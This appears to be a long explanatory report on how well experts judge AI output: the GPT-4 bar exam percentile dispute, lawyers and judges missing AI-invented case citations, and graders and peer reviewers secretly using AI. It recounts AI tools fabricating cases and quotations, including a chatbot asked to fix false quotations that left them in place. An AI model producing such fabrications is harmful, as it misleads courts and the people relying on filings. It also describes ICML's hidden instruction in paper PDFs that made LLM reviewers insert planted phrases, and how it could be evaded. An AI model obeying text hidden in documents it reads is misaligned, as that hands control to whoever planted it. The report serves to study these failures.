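Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Avoiding pandemic-era results doesn't explain the choice of February, since Martínez's July chart is from 2018. The discarded essay scores could matter only if they were much higher, because GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July, or an average of 4.9 out of 6 on the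 written answers instead of 4.2.

The two researchers also promised to correct misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Its abstract includes GPT-4's score and the fact that it passed, but no percentile.

### The essay marks

Martínez's second complaint is about the grading. Official bar exam graders receive training and a detailed guide to each question. Before they start, they all grade the same 30 essays blind and compare results until they give similar marks to essays of similar quality. Katz and colleagues don't report using a rubric or having any training in grading bar exams, and their graders knew that a model had written the answers.

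The representative answers were a poor substitute for a rubric because the state bars publish them without marks. Maryland's examiners say they are not average passing answers, but not necessarily perfect either. A grader who finds GPT-4's essay about as good as one of these still can't tell whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

The researchers also asked peers to check some of the marks. According to the draft, the peers received "blinded samples" and independently gave marks that were as high or higher. The final version calls these "selected samples" and no longer describes the assessments as independent. Neither version's main text states how many peers took part or how many answers they read.

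Even with the author's name hidden, graders might have recognized GPT-4's essays. Unlike those of candidates working against the clock, they contained almost no typing errors, which Katz mentions in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* as a clear sign that a computer had written them. The same article notes that one of his co-authors helped found Casetext, which was launching a GPT-4 product for lawyers. A second co-author also worked there. That doesn't mean the marks were biased, but it is another reason to want blind graders from outside the project.

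The two graders settled each mark together, so there is no figure for how well they agreed. Other studies give some idea of how much graders differ. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam graded by a method similar to Katz and colleagues'. Fifteen or sixteen graders marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Two typical graders would differ by less, since this gap is between the extremes of a large group. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one, so the lack of a point scheme probably matters.

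Small errors in the essay marks have a large effect on the percentile. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 had scored 9 points lower on the written half, it would have fallen from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July takers. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark out of 6. Grading eight tasks instead of one helps cancel random errors, but it doesn't correct for graders who are slightly too generous throughout.

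The evidence for the first complaint is stronger, because anyone can compare the same score on the February and July charts without judging any essays. The second complaint shows that the essay marks are uncertain, but not that they are too high, since Martínez did not have the essays regraded. He suspects that they are too high partly because GPT-4 did much worse on other exams that involve writing, such as an advanced school exam in English literature, where it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. Those results are weak evidence about legal analysis. Katz and colleagues report that they tried to err on the conservative side.

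### Why the pass probably stands

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times and got almost the same result, 75.6%. With 157 points from that half, GPT-4 needed only 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270, an average of about 3.4 out of 6 per task. It would really have failed in most states only if the graders had marked the eight written tasks too generously by an average of 0.8 marks.

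An error that large is possible, but it would mean the graders had badly misjudged the standard. They gave the earlier ChatGPT about 3 out of 6, so it would also mean that about two-thirds of GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT was not real. Martínez agrees that the marks would have to be very wrong to overturn the pass. Chicago-Kent College of Law reports that Katz made a similar point, that the multiple-choice score left a lot of room for error in the rest of the exam.

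### Grading models blind alongside people

A more direct way to compare a model with people is to mix its answers with theirs and have the usual examiners grade them all. In a 2023 study, *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, law professors at the University of Minnesota had already graded ChatGPT's answers to law-school exams blind, and ChatGPT passed. Blair-Stanek and colleagues later published law-school grades for GPT-4: a B in two tax courses, a B− in property, a C in law and economics and a C− in criminal law. Martínez describes these grades as below average.

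Those grades are hard to reconcile with the 90th percentile, but they are consistent with the mark of 4.2, which by Martínez's figures also puts GPT-4's written answers below the average first-time taker's.

A later study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), did more to disguise which answers came from AI. Eight language models answered Thai bar exam questions, with instructions to write like a student working by hand. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet that the human candidates used, then shuffled all the booklets. The three examiners didn't know that any of the candidates were models.

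Blinding removes one source of bias but doesn't make examiners agree. When all three Thai examiners graded the same 15 answers, their agreement (alpha) was 0.36, according to Nagl. It was 0.75 where the official grading rules explicitly covered the case, so much of the disagreement seems to come from gaps in the rules.

Other recent studies have also hidden the source of the answers from graders where possible. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) describes blind marking of Indian exam scripts written by people and by models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), US law reviews graded a model's answers to their citation-format exams, but some of the grading was open because blind grading wasn't always practical.

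Official examiners can also be much harsher than a grader who has only the model solution. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish committee graded three AI-written judgments from the qualifying exam for the public-procurement appeals board. It failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. GPT-4o graded the same judgments using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave them 85 to 90. The committee and GPT-4o broadly agreed on style and language and differed mainly on substance. Human graders might not have made GPT-4o's mistake, but the case shows that a grader can have the correct analysis and still give the wrong mark.

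### How well lawyers agree

In 1968, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Nearly sixty years later, three reviewers graded German case solutions blind. Models had written a third of the solutions, and the correlation for a single reviewer was 0.63. Both single-grader figures come from Nagl's survey and are well above the 0.34 for journal reviewers, although exam scripts probably vary more in quality than submitted papers do, which would raise the correlation.

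Agreement on rubric items is harder to interpret. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys marked 341 items on models' answers to research questions and matched the majority verdict 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.644. But if each attorney's own vote counted towards the majority, three attorneys who split two to one on every item would still match it 67% of the time. If the votes were counted this way, pairs of attorneys agreed on only about 67% of the actual items, with a kappa of about 0.3, not much better than for lawyers judging whether documents are relevant. Nagl instead lists the 0.64 as agreement between attorneys, which would make them considerably more consistent than HealthBench's physicians.

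Lawyers may be better at ranking answers than at marking them. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), the legal AI company Harvey supplied tasks, and law firms provided lawyers as graders. The researchers prompted a model to answer 30 of the tasks at three levels of quality. Nagl reports a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when the lawyers compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. This test favours pairwise comparison, because the better answers were better in every respect and nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers.

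Katz and colleagues' graders gave GPT-4 an average mark of 4.2 and put it ahead of ChatGPT on all eight written tasks. The ranking is probably more reliable than the average, but a percentile depends on the mark.

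## Why do lawyers and judges miss invented citations?

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about the quality of an essay, but not about whether a court case exists. A citation gives the volume and page of the decision, so anyone with access to a legal database can look it up in minutes. Even so, since 2023 lawyers have filed many documents citing cases that a language model had invented, and some of these documents got past several professionals before anyone noticed.

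These filings are a useful test of how experts read long AI text, because whether a citation exists doesn't depend on another expert's opinion and nobody planted the errors. But the lawyers and judges weren't paid graders, and many never tried to check the citations, so the cases are better evidence of whether experts look for errors than of how well they find them.

### From the drafter to the judge

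In a US lawsuit, a filing usually goes from the lawyer who drafts it to the one who signs it, then to the opposing lawyers, the judge's clerk and the judge. Checks have failed at each stage.

The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. Steven Schwartz researched a filing with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. According to Judge Kevin Castel's order of June 2023, LoDuca read it for style and flow but didn't look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a later federal appeals decision, counts seven invented cases in the filing. One had a real judge's name and a citation that led to a different case.

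Schwartz had searched for that case without finding it, but assumed ChatGPT had found it somewhere he couldn't. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases.

A senior lawyer's review can even introduce invented citations. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow reviewed a colleague's draft and added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them, and the colleague filed the draft without checking the additions. The prisoner's lawyers discovered the invented cases, and the judge removed three Butler Snow lawyers from the lawsuit.

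In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a California insurance dispute, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there put the material into a brief without knowing that it came from AI. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. Michael Wilner, whom the court had appointed to handle this part of the case, wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the decisions it cited. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that still contained at least six errors.

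Opposing lawyers also miss invented material. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment case before the California Court of Appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The other side apparently learned of this only when the court ordered the lawyer who filed it to explain himself. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to award his opponents their legal fees, noting that they hadn't alerted it to the problem.

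A trial judge who misses an invented case can make it part of a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) set aside a Georgia court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order for the judge, which *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes as a common practice in overburdened courts.

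Judges' own staff have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out errors in it. The errors included false quotations and, in Wingate's order, claims about people who had nothing to do with the case. Neals later said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) notes that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two judges for publishing faulty rulings.

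### A murder appeal in Georgia

The most instructive appeal of 2026 is probably the Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, because bad citations got through nearly every stage of the case. A jury had convicted Payne of murder, and she asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft briefs opposing a new trial and a proposed order for the trial judge, and she didn't verify the citations. The judge denied Payne's request in an order that was largely Leslie's work, and Payne appealed.

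According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026), the chief justice questioned Leslie about the citations at the hearing in March. The court then listed nine citations in the trial judge's order that didn't exist or didn't support the point they were cited for. Leslie admitted to twelve more bad citations in her trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the supreme court.

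Her recheck was incomplete, even though the state's highest court had ordered her to explain herself. She reported one of the twelve, Bryant v. State, as a real case that didn't support her argument, but the justices found that it doesn't seem to exist. They also found at least one misdescribed case she hadn't reported, Hamm v. State.

Bryant and Hamm both appeared in the trial judge's order, but neither was on the court's original list of nine. Unless the justices meant to list only examples, they too missed a non-existent case on a first pass, even though they already knew the order contained some. It is unclear from the opinion whether Payne's lawyers noticed anything.

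The court cancelled the order and suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. It also told the trial judge not to let lawyers for either side write the new order.

### What a list of caught cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 10 October version, which had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Worldwide, more than 800 cases involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

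Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry therefore doesn't always mean that someone was punished. The database also undercounts fake citations. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), this is because many errors go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they spot, and most state trial court decisions never reach the databases that researchers search.

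For the same reasons, the list can't give a miss rate. That would require knowing how many filings with invented citations courts received, including those nobody caught. If courts received 3,000 such filings and discussed 2,334 of them in writing, only 22% went uncaught. If they received 100,000 and discussed the same 2,334, nearly 98% did.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier count of documented hallucinations by the number of all recent US cases and gets one per 41,000 cases. That figure includes cases in which lawyers didn't use AI, and Clio acknowledges that it leaves out errors nobody caught. A court could get a much better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of old filings and counting how many of the fakes someone had noticed at the time.

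The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, and he doesn't consider the total very large. The decline could also be because the remaining errors are harder to notice. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

Free tools may not have improved as much. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of the time, significantly worse than earlier models. If errors were independent at that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. Real errors probably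 cluster, which would make the chance lower, but still far too high to file such a brief without reading it.

### Which lawyers get caught

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) covers 114 US cases in the database, up to October 2025, that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

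Pfefferkorn plausibly suggests that lawyers in small practices face more pressure and have less support. But her figures don't show that these lawyers make more errors per filing, because she didn't compare the figures with the share of lawsuits that small firms handle. Larger firms may also catch more errors before filing, or face opponents who are less likely to report errors to a judge.

Large firms make these mistakes too. Butler Snow and K&L Gates are in her sample. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of which the firm described as clerical.

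### Real cases, wrongly described

An invented case is the easiest kind of error to prove. A model can also attach a made-up quotation to a real case, or cite a real case for something it didn't decide. Searching a database will only show that the case exists, so someone has to read the case to discover these errors.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements from one reply brief. One of the misstatements was that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld the penalty. Heather Hersh, who wrote the brief, told the court she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges searched the sources she named and couldn't find the quotations in the case summaries there. Elrod writes that false quotations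 and false statements about real cases are now a common form of the problem, and are harder to recognise than fake cases.

Invented cases are still the most common error in the available counts. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are easier to find than the other errors, so their share of all errors in filings is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

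Specialised legal research tools retrieve documents from a legal database before the model answers, which is meant to prevent both kinds of error. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools from the two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, in 2024 and published the results in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the tools' hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it, so these aren't rates of invented cases. The tools have also changed since the tests.

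Lawyers have still got into trouble with such products. Vaquill AI reports that in a 2026 appeal, United States v. Farris, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies.

### Why nobody looked

The immediate cause in most of these cases is that nobody opened the cited decisions. Leslie admitted this, and Elrod concluded that Hersh had taken no steps to verify her brief. In Noland, according to TDCAA (2025), the court found that the lawyer plainly hadn't read the cases he cited. Most of these lawyers never checked the AI's claim against the evidence, unlike the clinicians in the experiments who examined a case themselves and still accepted wrong AI advice.

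People skipped many of these checks because they trusted a colleague. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, and K&L Gates trusted Ellis George. Having several people check citations helps only if they work independently. If five people independently caught half of all invented citations each, only about 3% would get past all five. But five readers may catch no more than one would, or may catch nothing, if each assumes that someone else has looked.

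Lawyers can keep trusting an AI tool even after being warned about its errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

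Time pressure probably contributes, especially in crowded courts. Bloomberg Government reports that one Texas judge complained her court had few resources to spare for finding AI errors. Most of the evidence about lawyers comes from people who were trying to avoid punishment. *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts had punished lawyers and found several recurring excuses. Lack of time is a better excuse for misdescribing cases than for citing invented ones, because reading 20 decisions may take a day, while confirming that they exist may take less than an hour.

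Invented citations look real, which helps explain why readers don't become suspicious. Charlotin told the Straits Times that legal citations follow a fixed pattern, which a model can easily imitate, and that no lawyer knows every past case. Wilner's reaction in Lacey suggests that invented authorities can even make an argument more persuasive. But anyone who searches for an invented case and takes a failed search seriously will catch it, so its realistic appearance matters mainly because it makes people less likely to search.

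Together, these explanations suggest that professionals miss invented citations mostly because of how they divide the work, and only partly because they can't recognise errors. With a misdescribed case, by contrast, a hurried reader can open the right decision and still miss that it doesn't support the point.

### Rules about checking

After Mata, the court that later decided Fletcher considered a rule requiring everyone to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after public comment, in which many people argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. According to UNC Law Library, Florida, by contrast, now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

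A certificate might prompt a forgetful lawyer to check citations, but it can't ensure that they do. Butler Snow already required its lawyers to get approval before using AI for legal research, but the partner in Johnson v. Dunn ignored that rule. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks and then file invented citations anyway.

Courts can instead demand copies of the cited authorities, which are harder to produce without checking. Charlotin's database includes a Montana order that made a man representing himself file paper copies of every authority he cited. This would expose most invented cases, as long as the copies came from a reliable source. When Castel demanded copies in Mata, the lawyers gave him text that ChatGPT had written.

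Money may also encourage lawyers to check the other side's citations. The refusal to award fees in Noland shows that missing an error can lose lawyers money, and Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* treats that refusal as a reason to check. In Illinois, by contrast, a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered fake citations. It isn't clear how much any of these measures reduces errors, because courts introduced them while AI tools and lawyers' habits were also changing.

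### Software that checks citations

Software can automate the simplest check, which is whether a cited case exists. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that looks up citations in its database of more than 18 million, as Hicks describes. A missing result doesn't prove that a case is fake, because free databases don't contain every decision.

Liu and colleagues tested more ambitious checking with LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Most came from federal appeals filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. The researchers inserted five kinds of error. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching.

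| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database search | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database search | 97.1% |
| The quotation isn't in the case | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the point | The text and an understanding of it | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

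The last figure is low because free databases often omit official page numbers. Besides the planted errors, the agent found more than ten citation mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made. A court would also need to know how often it flags correct citations, since clerks would have to investigate every false alarm.

These results support using software to screen every filing for invented cases, the step people most often skip. They give weaker support for relying on the software to judge what a case means, because it missed about one in six of the misdescribed cases. Lawyers can't get the same protection just by asking another chatbot. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that the lawyer in Noland ran ChatGPT's text through Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the 21 false quotations still reached the court.

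## How often do paid experts and reviewers let AI do the judging?

A grader who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and submits its choice as their own may leave no evidence, unlike a lawyer who files invented citations, which anyone can look up.

Developers often hire expert graders through data vendors, companies that recruit professionals and manage their work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Recruits write questions, ideal answers and rubrics, and grade models' outputs. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week (凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026).

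The pay can be good. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes an advert for copywriting work from $45 an hour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions that some grading of ChatGPT's answers pays more than $50 an hour. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week of this work as from 40 hours of helping families. A San Francisco doctor in the same article works about ten hours a week for Mercor on top of 50 to 60 hours of hospital night shifts.

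The work is also hurried and insecure. Longreads quotes a screenwriter who was hired for, then dropped from, seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. One contractor told bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that tasks that ran over went unpaid.

Graders paid by the hour have little reason to finish faster unless the task has a time limit. A grader who needs an hour for a task limited to 40 minutes has to rush, work unpaid or find a shortcut. A chatbot can compare two long answers and write a justification in seconds, and the vendor may not be able to tell that the grader used one.

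### An early estimate from crowd workers

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They analysed 46 summaries from 44 workers.

To detect AI use, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries written by people for an earlier study and summaries written by ChatGPT. In tests, it was right 99% of the time. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written at a cut-off of 50% probability and 15 at a cut-off of 98%, giving an estimate of 33–46%.

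According to keystroke logs, workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that false positives are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of human texts would still get all five right about 13% of the time. Pasting wasn't strong evidence of AI use either, since many workers had pasted from the abstract itself.

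The estimate doesn't apply to doctors or lawyers in 2026. It comes from workers who were earning about $15 an hour on a four-minute summarising task, and summarising is especially easy to give to a chatbot.

### Paid experts

The best recent evidence about paid graders is an investigation for the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

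Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using LLMs and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one, but it gave no numbers. There doesn't appear to be a reliable figure for how many expert graders secretly use AI. Counting dismissals wouldn't provide one, because it would miss the graders who weren't caught.

Hidden AI use is common in other workplaces. In a study of 48,340 people, about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules (cited in Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

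### AI-written conference reviews

Peer review is the best-measured comparison to expert grading. Like expert graders, peer reviewers are specialists who judge long documents. They disagreed with each other a great deal even before AI. Unlike the graders, they usually work without pay and submit prose that software can examine.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that reviewers had at least some AI help with 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the AI-detection company Pangram ran its own software on more than 70,000 public reviews for ICLR 2026. The software classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half.

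Pangram's software sorts text into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. The company measured false positives by running it on reviews for ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The software classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited.

That test doesn't cover people who write their own review and ask a model to tidy the English, which ICLR allowed. For *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them. They also had models write new reviews of the same papers. The two commercial detectors they tested did well except on polished text:

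| Type of review | Pangram says "AI" | GPTZero says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Human-written | 0% | 1% |
| Human-written, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The middle row may be too favourable, because the detectors' developers might have trained them on the same old reviews.

Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% may be too high, but light polishing can't explain most of it. Even if AI had polished every review it didn't write, and 3.1% of those were mistaken for AI-written reviews, the true share would still be about 19%. The larger uncertainty is about reviewers who read the paper, noted their criticisms and had a model write them up. AI produced the text of those reviews, but the judgement may have been the reviewer's own.

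### Three measures of the same ban

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used two sets of rules in 2026. The permissive rules let reviewers use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. The conservative rules banned LLMs, except for inadvertent use in tools such as grammar checkers. ICML did not assign the conservative rules to anyone who had asked for the permissive ones.

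*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to include both in its review. A person reading the paper normally wouldn't see it. When both phrases appeared in a review, someone checked for an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer complaining about the hidden text.

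Because the phrases are random, reviewers who write like a chatbot are no more likely to trigger a match. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of one or more false flags among all the reviews under the ban. However, the method misses many violations. Most models followed the instruction in over 80% of tests, but reviewers could reword the output or remove the instruction. The method was also public for almost the whole review period.

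The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban.

Kim and colleagues measured compliance with the same ban in two other ways. They ran an anonymous survey after the review process ended, and they used Pangram to classify a sample of reviews.

| Method | Share breaking the ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
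| Hidden phrases | about 1.5% of reviews | Misses reworded text |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | Depends on who answers, and how honestly |
| Pangram | about 48% of reviews | Includes mixed text and some permitted editing |

The survey figure comes from 165 of 732 respondents. It may be too low, because the survey excluded reviewers the organisers had caught, and some others may not have admitted what they did. The Pangram figure counts every review the software didn't class as human-written, including those with only some AI text.

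The closest figures on how many reviewers let AI do the judging are the survey answers from reviewers under the permissive rules, though none measures it directly. Of these reviewers, 14.8% said they had used an LLM to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, both of which the rules prohibited. Another 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention. So about one in seven admitted using an LLM for a central part of the judging, although they may still have made the final decision themselves.

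### Do the scores change?

At ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human-written ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi argues that reviewers must be letting AI do the judging, because if it only reworded their opinions, the scores shouldn't be higher. But reviewers who rely on AI might be more lenient anyway, or less confident about criticising the paper.

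ICML's organisers ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They took papers whose authors accepted either set of rules and randomly assigned a tenth of them to the ban. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive rules. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively.

The ban therefore made almost no difference to the outcome, but AI use could still have affected individual scores. Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for the other papers, so the ban affected only about a fifth of reviews. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.2 points, the two groups' average scores would differ by about 0.04, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

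### Two graders who copy the same model

Even if average scores stay the same, copied grades are no longer independent, and this can ruin a test of agreement.

Suppose two experts mark 1,000 criteria as met or not met. Each expert is right 85% of the time when working alone, a model is right 80% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. If neither expert copies the model, they disagree on 255 criteria, which an adjudicator can review, and are both wrong on about 23. If both copy the model on every criterion, they agree on all 1,000, including the 200 the model gets wrong, so the adjudicator has no disagreements to review.

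Now suppose a developer tests the same model as an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with the experts'. The middle column shows what happens if each expert copies a random 30% of verdicts:

| | No copying | 30% copied | All copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each expert's grades | 85.0% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Agreement between the experts | 74.5% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Agreement between an expert and the judge | 71.0% | 79.7% | 100% |

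When experts copy 30% of their judgments from the AI judge, their agreement with each other barely changes, so it gives no reason for suspicion. But the judge then seems to agree with the experts more than they agree with each other. The developer might conclude that the judge can replace the experts, even though 30% of the comparisons were between the judge's own judgments and copies of them.

Copying a model's grades doesn't always reduce accuracy. If the model were right 95% of the time, the copied grades would be better than the experts' own. That is quite possible, since GPT-5 found far more errors than the first-round graders in Cecil and Freedman's study. But the developer couldn't find the model's remaining errors by comparing its grades with labels that contain the same errors.

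Agreement below 100% doesn't prove that graders worked without AI. Graders who copied AI scores would still disagree sometimes, because they use different models and prompts, and even one model's scores vary between runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a test of AI-written conference reviews in which the most consistent model gave identical scores across ten runs for only 56.5% of papers.

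Disclosing AI assistance avoids much of this problem. If graders record their own verdict before they see the model's, researchers can keep both and use only the grader's to test an LLM judge. AI assistance can also improve reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback on their reviews revised them, and blinded assessors found the revised reviews more informative.

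### What might deter hidden copying

A ban has some effect by itself. ICML randomly assigned willing reviewers to either a ban on AI use or permissive rules, and Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35% under the permissive rules. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed, so clearer rules and more time per task might help, in addition to punishment.

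Vendors also monitor workers' computers. A contractor in 凤凰网's article had to install monitoring software before she could start work at Mercor. Such software may record pasted text, but it can't detect a chatbot used on a phone.

AI-detection software works on written justifications, but many grades don't include one. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that a model's film ratings were statistically equivalent to people's, but couldn't show this for political fact-checks. On some tasks, the grades alone may not reveal that a grader copied them from AI.

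Even for prose, one internal document that Cox obtained bans contractors who check others' work from using detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable. The contractors must instead look for an overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive wording, many em dashes and very fast work. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that the best detectors are more reliable than the document implies on text of a few hundred words, and it isn't clear how often people who judge by eye accuse someone wrongly. For its 2026 reviews, ICLR used detectors to select suspicious reviews but acted only on concrete evidence, such as invented references.

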